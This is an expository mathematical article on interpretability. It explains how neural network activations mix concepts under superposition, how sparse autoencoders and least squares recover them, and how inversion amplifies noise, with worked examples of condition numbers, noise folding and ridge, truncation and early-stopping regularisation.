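# Separating Mixed Neural Network Activations into Concepts, and Controlling the Noise This Amplifies

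## Activations, concepts and how they are mixed

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from earlier lists. The list that one layer produces for one input is an *activation*. It is a vector y of m numbers, and in language models m runs to thousands. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives 4,096 as a typical width. Nobody assigns a meaning to these numbers. Training sets the network's weights so that the output is right, and the properties the network has detected in the input (such as that a text is in French or mentions a dog) are spread across the activation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute, try to separate activations into such properties.

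A *concept* is a property of the input that the network represents; many papers call it a "feature". The term is loosely defined. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They used the third without insisting on it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) still listed the unclear nature of features among the field's most significant open questions. The mathematics requires only that each concept has a strength on each input, which is zero when the concept is absent.

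### The linear mixing model

The usual working assumption is that concepts combine by addition. Each concept has a *concept direction*, a vector of m numbers, and a concept that is present contributes its direction to the activation, scaled by its strength. With n concepts in all,

y = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + e, or in short y = Dz + e.

The *dictionary* D is an m × n matrix whose columns are the concept directions. The vector z is the *code*, which lists the n concept strengths for this activation. The remainder e is the *noise*, which here means anything the chosen dictionary and code leave out.

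It is surprising that a network full of nonlinear steps would add up its concepts like this, and whether it does has to be tested empirically. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) fed an image network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of both together, and found that the sum of the first two activations approximated the third. Ten further examples supported this result against a baseline, while the raw pixels did not add up in this way. Subtraction also worked. The activation for an elephant, plus that for a pink ball, minus that for a ball, had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the activation for a pink elephant. These few examples with simple objects make the linear model plausible as an approximation but do not establish it for every concept (the section "Where linear mixing fails" covers the contrary evidence). As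 Elhage and colleagues stress, the model claims only that the map from concepts to activations is linear. A concept can still be a complicated function of the input, as whether a text is in French is a complicated function of its letters.

The equation has two unknowns, the code and the dictionary. An analyst must infer the code from a single activation, because it changes with every input, and learn the dictionary, which is the same for all inputs, from a great many activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore separate the question of whether a known dictionary determines the code from the question of whether the activations determine the dictionary. Without further assumptions, the activations do not determine the dictionary. For any invertible n-by-n matrix M, the dictionary DM with the code M⁻¹z produces exactly the same activations as D with z. For example, if a network has one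 direction for "cat" and one for "car", an analyst could replace them with directions for "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", adjust the strengths, and reproduce every activation. The original directions are preferable because a picture of a cat alone needs only one nonzero strength instead of two. This preference for few active concepts is called *sparsity*, and it means that only k of the n concepts are active on any input, with k much smaller than n.

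### Superposition

If the network represented no more concepts than it has dimensions, and their directions were linearly independent, a known dictionary would settle the matter, at least without noise: one linear map would turn activations back into codes. *Superposition* is the case where n exceeds m. More than m directions cannot all be perpendicular in a space of m dimensions, so some overlap, and a reading taken along one of them picks up the others. This false signal is *interference*. In symbols, the reading for concept i is the dot product

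dᵢ·y = (dᵢ·dᵢ)zᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (dᵢ·dⱼ)zⱼ + dᵢ·e,

where the first term is the signal, the sum is the interference and the last term is the noise.

Sanjeev Arora and colleagues suggested in the 2010s that the vector for a word with several meanings is a sum of vectors for the separate meanings. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) cites the example Arora and colleagues gave of "tie", whose vector splits into parts close to clothing and to competition records. But there was no network in which anyone could check the claim against known concepts until Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, built some in 2022. Their work is the best-known demonstration of the idea.

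Their toy networks receive a list z of n strengths, each zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Each network compresses the list to m numbers, y = Dz, and then approximates the original list as ReLU(Dᵀy + b). Here Dᵀy is the list of readings along the concept directions, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts D and b to reduce the squared error, weighted by each concept's importance. Because the experimenters defined the concepts themselves, they could inspect the trained D to see whether and how the network represented each one.

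With five concepts and two dimensions, the outcome depended on sparsity. When the concepts were always active, the network represented only the two most important ones, in perpendicular directions. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU represented only the m most important concepts, however sparse the data was.

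The arithmetic for an ideal pentagon shows why the ReLU matters. When one concept is active with strength 1, its own reading is 1, its two neighbours read 0.31, and the two concepts on the far side read −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and an offset of −0.31 removes the neighbours' readings. The offset also lowers the true reading to 0.69, but slightly longer directions compensate for this. Five concepts therefore fit into two dimensions without error, as long as only one is active. When two concepts that are not neighbours are active, each reads 0.19, which is below the cut-off, so the readout misses both. The inactive concept between them reads 0.62, so the readout wrongly reports it as present.

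Whether superposition is worthwhile therefore depends on how often such collisions happen. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work this out for the smallest case, two concepts in one dimension. Each concept is independently on (1) with probability p and off (0) otherwise. They are stored as y = z₁ − z₂ and read as ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y). The readings are wrong only when both concepts are on, which happens with probability p², so the expected total squared error is 2p². Storing one concept exactly and always treating the other as absent gives an expected error of p. At p = 0.01, the error is 0.0002 with superposition and 0.01 without it. The best linear readout of y accounts for only half of each concept's variance, however rare the concepts are, so weak results from a linear readout are poor evidence that a concept is missing from an activation.

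The number of directions that are *almost* perpendicular, up to a fixed small overlap, can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, m. This is the main reason to expect that real networks, which have thousands of dimensions, hold far more concepts than dimensions, but it remains an inference. Ordinary training can produce superposition in toy networks when concepts are sparse, but Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear which of their findings would carry over to real networks, and they were most doubtful about the neat geometry.

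### Neurons that respond to several concepts

Here, a neuron is one of the m coordinates of the activation. Early interpretability researchers studied neurons one at a time, hoping that each stood for one thing, but they often found *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Brains also have polysemantic neurons. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that in the experiments behind the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", the same cell also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star.

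Superposition makes such neurons unavoidable, because when there are more concepts (n) than neurons (m), there cannot be a separate neuron for each concept. In the pentagon, with one concept pointing along the first axis, the first neuron responds to that concept with weight 1, to two others with weight 0.31 and to the remaining two with weight −0.81. The neuron's value alone is not enough to tell which concept is active.

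However, neurons can respond to several concepts without superposition. If two concepts in two dimensions each lie along one axis, each neuron represents exactly one concept. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes the neurons carry 0.71(z₁ − z₂) and 0.71(z₁ + z₂), so both neurons respond to both concepts. The directions are still perpendicular, so the concepts don't interfere, and turning the axes back restores the original arrangement without loss. Shi and colleagues use this case to argue that superposition should be defined by the overlaps between directions, which rotation leaves unchanged, rather than by the behaviour of neurons, which depends on the choice of axes.

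The amount of rotation to expect depends on the layer. In the toy networks above, rotating the compressed vector and adjusting the weights to match gives an equivalent network, so concepts have no reason to align with the axes. The same is true of some important vectors in language models, including the "residual stream", the running total passed from layer to layer. Applying a ReLU to each coordinate separately breaks this symmetry and can give concepts a reason to align with the axes. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks with such a layer, using ten concepts and five neurons. They found neurons devoted to a single concept when concepts were dense, and polysemantic neurons as concepts became sparser. Some networks contained both kinds.

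If rotation is the only problem, the analyst needs a better set of m axes, and classical methods might find one. An example is principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. Under superposition, no set of m axes is enough, which Sharkey and colleagues give as a key reason the field turned away from such methods.

### Where the approach came from

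Neuroscience already had a technique for finding more directions than dimensions. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a dictionary of elements from which they could rebuild small patches of natural photographs, with only a few elements active per patch. The elements they found were short, oriented edges, much like the patterns that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. Their method, *sparse coding*, solves an optimisation problem for each data point, balancing accurate reconstruction against the number or total strength of active elements, and improves the dictionary in the process.

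Others then applied sparse coding to language. Klindt and colleagues report a test in which people had to spot the odd one out in a group of words that an algorithm had built from word vectors. They succeeded 57% of the time with the raw vectors and 71% after sparse coding. By 2021 researchers had applied sparse coding to BERT, an early transformer language model.

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues listed sparse coding, which would recover the directions after a model is trained, as one way to deal with superposition. That December, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge proposed a method that needs little computation in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that produces a sparse code in one pass and rebuilds the activation from it. They generated artificial activations from known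 random directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, and trained the autoencoder only to reconstruct these activations, with a penalty on large codes. They were slightly surprised that the learned dictionary closely matched the true directions for penalty strengths spanning almost a factor of ten. When the penalty was too weak, the autoencoder reconstructed the activations well but learned the wrong directions, so a low reconstruction error doesn't prove that the dictionary is correct. On a small language model, whose true directions were unknown, the results differed enough from the artificial ones that Conjecture called for further experiments before drawing conclusions.

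### An ill-posed problem

Computing an activation from concepts takes only multiplication and addition. Going back is an *inverse problem*, which Siltanen (2014), in a lecture course at the University of Helsinki, describes as interpreting an indirect measurement. Here the activation is the measurement and the code is the unknown. In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard defined a problem as *well-posed* if a solution exists for all data, is unique, and depends continuously on the data. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Well-posed problem* states the last condition, stability, more precisely as the requirement that for any tolerance on the answer, there is a tolerance on the data that guarantees it. A problem that fails any of these conditions is *ill-posed*. According to TU Berlin's *Hadamard Well-Posedness*, mathematicians long regarded such problems as pathological, until Andrey Tikhonov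 developed a systematic theory for solving them from the 1940s to the 1960s.

Under superposition, an activation does not determine a unique set of concept strengths, even when the dictionary is known exactly and there is no noise. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with red, green and blue as unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The vectors sum to zero, so adding equal amounts of all three leaves the activation unchanged. A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3) therefore land on the same point, as does every mixture in between.

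If at most two colours can be active and strengths cannot be negative, only the dark red remains, and every point in the plane has exactly one code. Both restrictions are needed, since (0, −1/3, −1/3) would also fit if negative strengths were allowed. The restrictions also rule out salmon and white, which need all three colours. An analyst who assumes sparsity will therefore get a single but wrong code for an input that violates it.

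Requiring sparsity can also leave an activation without an exact code, or make the code unstable. Suppose the directions again form the pentagon and the code may contain only one active concept. Most activations then have no exact code, so we take the nearest fit and assign the remainder to e. An activation halfway between two neighbouring directions fits both equally well. A tiny change in the activation then determines which of the two concepts is chosen, so the code jumps while the activation hardly moves. Continuity would rule out such jumps, but it is a weak guarantee, because a continuous method can still turn a 1% error in the activation into a 50% error in the code.

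### What counts as noise

In the model y = Dz + e, the noise e is mainly the part of the activation that Dz leaves out. In most inverse problems, an instrument adds random errors to the measurement. A network's activation can be read directly, and the same input gives the same activation each time, apart from small numerical differences, so repeating the measurement does not average the noise away.

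Some of the noise comes from concepts. A code limited to k active entries drops concepts that are only faintly present, and many faint contributions can add up to a sizeable vector. Other concepts have no column in the dictionary, usually because they appear too rarely in the training data to be discovered. If such a concept overlaps with others, adding it to the dictionary would turn the noise it causes into interference. The noise also includes structure that no short sum of directions captures, such as a concept that the network encodes nonlinearly or a component that is spread over all dimensions on every input. Rounding error is usually the smallest source. Networks often compute with 16-bit numbers, and in the common bfloat16 format each stored value can be off by up to about 0.4%.

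Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the *residual*, the activation minus the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, in two sizes of Google's language model Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. A linear function of the activation predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the residual itself, and between 70% and 95% of the variance of its squared length. Predicting the residual itself is weaker evidence of structure than predicting its squared length, because e is part of y, and a regression can recover even random noise that lies in dimensions the modelled concepts do not use. Engels and colleagues argue that a linear function can predict the squared length well if the residual is mostly a sum of rarely active, nearly perpendicular concepts that the dictionary lacks, and less well if it is dense noise. The residual also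 contains mistakes that the autoencoder makes about concepts it has learned, which are errors in the code and would remain if e were zero.

This kind of noise biases the readings. If a missing concept's direction has a cosine of 0.3 with a dictionary direction of length 1, the missing concept adds 0.3 times its own contribution to the reading for that dictionary direction every time it is active, always with the same sign.

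## Why solving directly for the concepts amplifies noise

The dot product of an activation with one concept direction picks up interference because it does not account for the other directions. An analyst who knows the dictionary can instead solve for all the concept strengths at once. If the directions are linearly independent, this removes the interference, but it can amplify the noise, especially when directions nearly coincide. The numbers below assume that every direction has length 1. This is only a choice of units, since doubling a direction's length and halving its strength leaves the activation unchanged.

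### Least squares and the pseudo-inverse

The method of least squares chooses the code z that minimises ‖y − Dz‖², the squared length of the residual. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each strength zᵢ is zero, which gives

dᵢ·(y − Dz) = 0 for every i.

The residual is therefore perpendicular to every concept direction. If it still leaned towards one of them, a little more of that concept would improve the fit. Together, the n conditions form the *normal equations*,

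DᵀDz = Dᵀy.

The right-hand side lists the n readings dᵢ·y. The matrix DᵀD contains the dot products between all pairs of directions, with ones on the diagonal and the overlaps everywhere else. If the directions are independent, which requires n ≤ m, this matrix has an inverse and exactly one code solves the equations:

ẑ = (DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀy = D⁺y.

The matrix D⁺ is the *pseudo-inverse* of D. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes two uses for it. D⁺ gives the best fit when no exact solution exists, and the shortest solution when there are many. The second use matters when there are more concepts than dimensions.

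Substituting y = Dz + e into the formula gives

ẑ = z + D⁺e.

Solving directly for the concepts removes the interference, no matter how many are active. The remaining error is the noise multiplied by a matrix that depends only on the dictionary.

### Two overlapping directions

A small example, reused in later sections, has two dimensions and two concepts with directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.96, 0.28). The cosine of the angle between them is 0.96, so the angle is about 16 degrees. Only the first concept is active, with strength 1, so the true code is (1, 0).

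Without noise, the activation is also (1, 0). The readings are 1 and 0.96, so anyone relying on them would conclude that the second concept is almost as active as the first, whereas least squares returns the correct code.

Now suppose the noise is (0, 0.1) and the analyst observes (1, 0.1). The two equations to solve are

z₁ + 0.96z₂ = 1 and 0.28z₂ = 0.1.

The second equation gives z₂ = 0.357, and the first then gives z₁ = 0.657. The error in the code is (−0.343, 0.357), which has length 0.495, almost five times the error of 0.1 in the activation. The second concept, which is absent, appears at more than a third of full strength.

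The readings show how this happens. With the noise they are 1 and 0.988, and the normal equations give

z₂ = (0.988 − 0.96 × 1) / (1 − 0.96²) = 0.028 / 0.0784 = 0.357.

Subtracting the interference expected from the first concept leaves 0.028 in the numerator, all of it noise. Dividing by 0.0784 multiplies that noise by almost 13. Because the two directions are so similar, only a small part of the activation distinguishes the concepts. Any method that separates them exactly has to scale up that part, including the noise in it.

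### Singular values and the condition number

With more than two concepts, the *singular value decomposition* does the same bookkeeping. It writes any dictionary as

D = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where the vⱼ are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of codes, the uⱼ are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of activations, and the *singular values* sⱼ are positive numbers. Each vⱼ is a pattern of concept strengths, and D turns it into the activation sⱼuⱼ. The pseudo-inverse reverses each of these steps:

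D⁺ = (1/s₁)v₁u₁ᵀ + (1/s₂)v₂u₂ᵀ + ….

An error of length ε along uⱼ therefore becomes an error of length ε/sⱼ along vⱼ.

In the example, DᵀD has eigenvalues 1 + 0.96 and 1 − 0.96, so the singular values of D are their square roots, 1.4 and 0.2. The value 1.4 corresponds to the pattern (1, 1)/√2, in which both concepts rise together, and 0.2 corresponds to (1, −1)/√2, in which one rises as the other falls. This second pattern barely changes the activation, so a little noise in the activation can cause a large error along that pattern in the code. The noise (0, 0.1) lies almost entirely along the direction for the smaller singular value, u₂ = (0.14, −0.99), so its amplification is close to the maximum of 1/0.2 = 5. Noise of the same length along d₁ would give the code (1.1, 0), with no amplification.

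The singular values also explain why even small noise can do so much damage. Mixing multiplies the part of the code along vⱼ by sⱼ, and inversion divides by sⱼ, so the signal comes back unchanged. The noise has not gone through the mixing, so dividing it by a small sⱼ amplifies it. *Regularizing Ill-Posed Inverse Problems* (2025), a tutorial on deblurring, uses a blurring matrix for 500 samples whose largest singular value is more than 100,000 times its smallest. Direct inversion recovered the original signal from exact data. When the tutorial added random noise with a standard deviation of only 1/100,000 of the length of the data vector, the amplified noise swamped the recovered signal, because random noise spreads roughly evenly over all the singular directions, including those where blurring leaves almost none of the signal.

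The ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest is the *condition number*, which *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026), a set of lecture notes, gives as the usual measure of how hard a finite problem is to invert. It limits the growth of relative error. The error in the code is at most ‖e‖/s_min, and the noiseless activation is at most s_max times as long as the code, so

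(relative error in the code) ≤ (s_max/s_min) × (relative error in the activation).

The example has a condition number of 7, so a 10% error in the activation can produce an error of up to 70% in the code. The case above produced an error of 49.5%. The error reaches 70% when both concepts are equally active and the noise points along u₂.

For two directions with cosine c, the singular values are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c), which gives:

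| Cosine between the directions | Smallest singular value | Largest amplification | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| 0.96 | 0.2 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 10 | 14 |

Moderate overlap does little harm when there are only two concepts. With more, checking each pair for overlap is not enough, because a direction can lie close to a combination of others without lying close to any one of them. For example, a third direction might point halfway between two perpendicular ones, tilted out of their plane by about 6 degrees. No pair has a cosine above 0.71, yet the smallest singular value is 0.07, so noise can grow 14-fold.

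How much directions overlap depends partly on the method used to learn the dictionary. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) compared the overlaps in several dictionaries and found that standard sparse autoencoders tend to learn directions that are all close to perpendicular. An autoencoder based on matching pursuit, which selects one direction at a time and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next, could learn closely aligned directions as long as they were not active on the same input. A well-conditioned dictionary may therefore reflect the learning method as much as the network.

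### The average error

The singular values bound the worst case. For an average, suppose that the noise has mean zero and is independent in each dimension, with variance σ². When n ≤ m and the directions are independent, the error D⁺e then has the covariance

σ²D⁺(D⁺)ᵀ = σ²(DᵀD)⁻¹.

In the example,

(DᵀD)⁻¹ = (1/0.0784) × [1, −0.96; −0.96, 1],

with the semicolon separating the rows. Each strength has a variance of 12.8σ², or a standard deviation of 3.6σ, where perpendicular directions would give σ. The two errors have a correlation of −0.96, so an overestimate of one concept nearly always comes with an underestimate of the other. Their sum has a standard deviation of only 1.01σ, while their difference has one of 7.1σ. An analyst can therefore trust the total activity of the pair, and may do better to report the two as one concept than to report an unreliable split.

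Concepts missing from the dictionary break these assumptions by biasing the readings, and inversion amplifies this bias just as it amplifies random error. For example, the noise (0, 0.1) could be a missing third concept with direction (0, 1) and strength 0.1. It would add 0 and 0.028 to the two readings, but −0.343 and 0.357 to the two strengths estimated by least squares.

Errors in the readout itself have a different effect, which tends to grow with the length of the activation. If the analyst's matrix differs from D⁺ by a small matrix Δ, the code is off by Δy. Combining concepts produces a longer activation when their directions are positively aligned. With both concepts at strength 1, the example's activation has length 1.98, compared with 1.41 if the directions were perpendicular. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) uses a similar argument to predict that if a language model's later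 layers decode concepts imperfectly, the model will make more mistakes on inputs that combine concepts with correlated directions.

### More concepts than dimensions

Under superposition the directions cannot be independent, so some nonzero codes w satisfy Dw = 0, as equal amounts of red, green and blue did in the colour example. These codes form the *null space* of D, which has at least n − m dimensions. The matrix DᵀD therefore has no inverse, so the normal equations have infinitely many solutions.

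The pseudo-inverse selects the shortest one, the *minimum-norm solution*. If the directions span all m dimensions, the formula is

ẑ = Dᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹y.

The minimum-norm code reproduces the activation exactly. It has no null-space component, because one would add length without improving the fit, so it omits any null-space component of the true code.

Suppose the analyst discovers the missing third concept and adds (0, 1) to the dictionary. The true code is now (1, 0, 0.1), which reproduces the observation (1, 0.1) exactly, so no noise remains. The null space of the dictionary consists of all multiples of (−0.96, 1, −0.28). The minimum-norm solution is (0.526, 0.494, −0.038), which divides the first concept's activation almost evenly between the first concept and the second, which is absent, and gives the third the wrong sign. The error has length 0.70, which is larger than before even though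 the dictionary is now complete.

The condition number does not reflect this error. The enlarged dictionary has singular values 1.41 and 1, so its condition number has fallen from 7 to 1.41. However, singular values describe only the parts of the code that affect the activation, and here the whole error lies in the null space. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* explains that least squares supplies a solution when no exact one exists, choosing the shortest makes it unique, and in finite dimensions the result depends continuously on the data. Finding the shortest code therefore satisfies all three of Hadamard's conditions, but they do not require that code to be the true one. The shortest code is also rarely sparse, because splitting the activation among several overlapping concepts makes the squared length smaller. The section "When sparsity makes the answer unique and stable"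 explains when choosing the sparsest code instead succeeds.

### Error floors for linear readouts

Perhaps some other linear method does better. Any linear readout multiplies the activation by an n × m matrix R, and its error is

Ry − z = (RD − I)z + Re.

The first term contains interference and lost signal, and the second contains the noise. When n ≤ m and the directions are independent, the pseudo-inverse makes RD equal to the identity matrix I, so the first term vanishes. When n > m, no R can do this, because RD has rank at most m and I has rank n.

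Shi and colleagues calculate how small the first term can be without noise, assuming that the concept strengths are uncorrelated and have mean zero and the same variance τ². The closest that a matrix of rank m can come to the identity leaves a total squared error of

τ²(n − m).

The minimum-norm solution achieves this lower bound for every dictionary whose directions span the m dimensions. Guessing zero for every concept gives an error of τ²n, so the best linear readout accounts for a fraction m/n of the variance.

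The plain readings dᵢ·y correspond to R = Dᵀ. Shi and colleagues call this a *tied* readout, because it uses the concept directions themselves as readout directions. Its error is τ² times the sum of the squared overlaps between different directions, and that sum is at least n(n − m)/m. To prove this, note that the eigenvalues of DᵀD add up to n and at most m of them are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least n²/m, with equality when m of them equal n/m. The squared entries of DᵀD have the same total as the squared eigenvalues, so subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves at least n²/m − n = n(n − m)/m.

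Dictionaries that reach the bound satisfy DDᵀ = (n/m)I, and mathematicians call them *unit-norm tight frames*. Their directions cover the space evenly, as the pentagon's do. For such a dictionary, the tied readout's error is exactly n/m times that of the best linear readout. For the pentagon, the tied readout's error is 7.5τ² and the best linear readout's is 3τ². With 4,096 dimensions and 32,768 concepts, the ratio is 8, and the tied readout's error is seven times that of guessing zero.

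For a unit-norm tight frame, the analyst learns nothing new from this improvement about which concepts are active. The pseudo-inverse is (m/n)Dᵀ, so the best linear readout is the tied readings multiplied by m/n. This shrinks the signal and the interference by the same factor, which lowers the squared error but leaves the order of the concepts from strongest to weakest unchanged.

The readings can still be useful when the floor is high. Suppose a single concept is active with strength 1 in the larger dictionary. Its own reading is 1. The other 32,767 readings should be zero, but interference gives them a typical size of 0.015, so their squares add up to about 7, against 1 for the signal. If no overlap is far above the typical size, a cut-off at 0.5, which is a nonlinear step, removes all these errors. A 2026 theorem by Garg and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues also review, shows that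 for a fixed number of active concepts and a fixed error per reading, one linear map can read a number of concepts that grows exponentially with m. This is compatible with the floor because the theorem limits the error of each reading separately, while the floor applies to the sum of the squared errors.

The floor also depends on assuming equal and uncorrelated strengths. If two concepts are never active together, their overlap matters less than the formula implies, and if some concepts vary far more than others, a readout can favour those. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) measured interference in sparse autoencoders trained on the small language model Pythia-160M, weighting the overlaps by how the concepts were used in the data. This detected interactions that the angles between directions alone did not show.

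### Noise folding

So far the noise has entered after the mixing. It can also enter before, as small random strengths on concepts that ought to be at zero. Compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries, long paid little attention to this case. Arias-Castro and Eldar (2011), in *Noise Folding in Compressed Sensing*, analysed the model

y = D(z + g) + e,

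where g is a vector of n independent errors with variance σ₀² and e has variance σ² in each dimension, as before. The total noise in the activation is Dg + e, with the covariance σ₀²DDᵀ + σ²I. For a unit-norm tight frame this is independent noise with the variance

(n/m)σ₀² + σ²

in each dimension. Every one of the n concepts contributes its error, including those that are inactive, and all of these contributions land in only m dimensions. This is *noise folding*. When g is the main source of noise, it lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of n/m.

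Other dictionaries behave in nearly the same way if DDᵀ is close to (n/m)I. The analyst can then rescale the activation to make the noise equally strong in every direction, and Arias-Castro and Eldar proved that this rescaling barely changes the properties of the dictionary that sparse recovery relies on. Randomly chosen directions meet the requirement when n/m is large. Under Arias-Castro and Eldar's bounds for Gaussian random directions, the guarantee takes effect at roughly 20 concepts per dimension. The directions in a trained network are not random, so an analyst would have to check DDᵀ for that network's dictionary.

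Knowing which concepts are active does not prevent the loss. In *The Pros and Cons of Compressive Sensing for Wideband Signal Acquisition*, Davenport, Laska and colleagues (2012) studied a radio receiver that looks for a few transmissions in a wide band of frequencies. They gave the recovery method the true active frequencies, so it only had to estimate their strengths by least squares. Each doubling of n/m still halved the signal-to-noise ratio, a loss of 3 decibels. They also cite results showing that, for Gaussian noise, no recovery algorithm or choice of fewer than n linear measurements avoids this loss.

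In a numerical example, 32,768 concepts form a unit-norm tight frame in 4,096 dimensions. Fifty of them are active with strength 1, and their directions are nearly perpendicular to each other. Every concept also has a random background strength with a standard deviation of 0.05, and there is no other noise.

- If the analyst could observe the strengths directly, each active one would be off by about 0.05. The signal-to-noise ratio, in squared strengths, would be 50/(50 × 0.0025) = 400.
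- In the activation, the noise has a variance of 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02 in each dimension. Over all dimensions this adds up to 82, while the squared length of the signal is about 50, so the faint background outweighs the active concepts.
- If the analyst knows which 50 concepts are active, least squares ignores most of this noise, because most of it lies outside the 50 dimensions that their directions span. Each strength is still off by about √0.02 = 0.14, and the ratio is 50/(50 × 0.02) = 50, one eighth of 400.

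An analyst who doesn't know which concepts are active also has to find them. If the folded noise is Gaussian, it alone pushes about seven inactive concepts above a cut-off of 0.5. Observing the concepts directly would produce almost no false alarms at this cut-off, because 0.5 is ten times the background's standard deviation.

*Damping Noise-Folding and Enhanced Support Recovery in Compressed Sensing* (Artina, Fornasier and Peter, 2018) analyses this search for vectors with a few large entries and many small ones. It shows that a standard sparse recovery method easily misidentifies the large entries once the combined length of the small ones approaches the threshold that defines a large entry. In the case above, the background's combined length is about 9 and each active strength is 1, so the paper's guarantees do not apply.

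The ratio also varies with which concepts are active, because some combinations produce longer activations than others. The effect is small for Gaussian random directions. *On the SNR Variability in Noisy Compressed Sensing* (Lavrenko, Römer and colleagues, 2016) derives a relative spread of √(2/m), or about 2% for 4,096 dimensions. The effect can be much larger when directions are close together. In the two-concept example, the codes (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same length, but the squared lengths of their activations are 3.92 and 0.08.

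The noise-folding results come from signal processing and assume independent errors of equal size on every entry, so applying them to faint background concepts in a neural network is an inference. In the closest match to that case, Davenport and colleagues observed that signals with many small entries suffer a similar loss even without random noise, because the small entries act as noise for the large ones. They expect this loss to be worse than ordinary noise folding, since fewer entries are recoverable as n/m grows and the rest join the background. Engels and colleagues found that a linear function predicts much of the residual's squared length, which is compatible with such a background in language models but does not measure how strong it is or whether its parts are independent. Training could also have arranged the directions so that concepts that are often faintly present together interfere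 little with the important ones, in which case the factor n/m would overstate the damage.

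## Quadratic penalties, truncation and early stopping

The pseudo-inverse divides each component of the activation by its singular value sⱼ, so noise grows most where sⱼ is smallest. An analyst can limit this noise by recovering less of the code along these weak directions. This is a form of *regularisation*, which means adding a penalty, a constraint or a stopping rule that favours some solutions and makes the answer stable. In *Regularization of Inverse Problems by Neural Networks*, Haltmeier and Nguyen (2020) also require that, as the noise shrinks to zero, the answer approaches the solution the analyst would choose for exact data. A fixed amount of damping distorts the code even when there is no noise, so to meet this requirement the damping has to depend on the noise level.

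### Filter factors

The three classical methods all produce codes of the form

ẑ = Σⱼ φⱼ (uⱼ·y / sⱼ) vⱼ,

where the *filter factor* φⱼ is the fraction of the component along vⱼ that the method keeps. Least squares keeps everything, so all its factors are 1. Cornelio, Porta and colleagues (2013), in *On the filtering effect of iterative regularization algorithms for linear least-squares problems*, derive the factors for the other methods.

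*Truncated singular value decomposition* keeps the r largest singular values and discards the rest. Its filter factors are 1 for j ≤ r and 0 otherwise, and it multiplies noise by at most 1/sᵣ.

*Tikhonov regularisation*, which statisticians call *ridge regression*, minimises

‖y − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖²,

where the penalty λ sets the price of a long code. Setting the derivative to zero gives (DᵀD + λI)z = Dᵀy. For any positive λ these equations have exactly one solution, even when there are more concepts than dimensions. The filter factors are

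φⱼ = sⱼ² / (sⱼ² + λ).

Components along directions with sⱼ² far above λ stay almost unchanged, and those with sⱼ² = λ are halved. Noise along uⱼ is multiplied by sⱼ/(sⱼ² + λ), which is never more than 1/(2√λ), however badly conditioned the dictionary is.

*Landweber iteration* is gradient descent on the squared residual. It starts from z = 0 and repeats

z ← z + αDᵀ(y − Dz)

with a fixed step size α, which must lie between 0 and 2/s₁² for the iteration to converge. Each step closes a fraction αsⱼ² of the remaining gap along vⱼ, so after t steps

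φⱼ = 1 − (1 − αsⱼ²)ᵗ.

Gradient descent fits strong directions within a few steps and weak ones only after many, so stopping early damps the weak ones. *Least-squares methods with Poissonian noise* describes the number of iterations as playing the role of the ridge penalty. For very weak directions, early stopping and the ridge penalty damp equally when λ = 1/(αt), where λ is the ridge penalty, α is the step size and t is the number of steps.

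The two-concept example has singular values 1.4 and 0.2. A ridge penalty of 0.04 equals the square of the smaller singular value, so it halves the amplification along the weak direction from 5 to 2.5. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 closes 98% of the gap along the strong direction in its first step but only 2% per step along the weak one. Stopping after 34 steps has almost the same effect as the ridge penalty. The table compares the methods when the true code is (1, 0) and the noise is (0, 0.1) or (0, 0.3).

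| Method | Factor for s = 1.4 | Factor for s = 0.2 | Largest amplification | Code without noise | Error at noise 0.1 | Error at noise 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1 | 1 | 5 | (1, 0) | 0.495 | 1.49 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.5 | (0.74, 0.24) | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Landweber, 34 steps | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.5 | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.60 | 1.09 |
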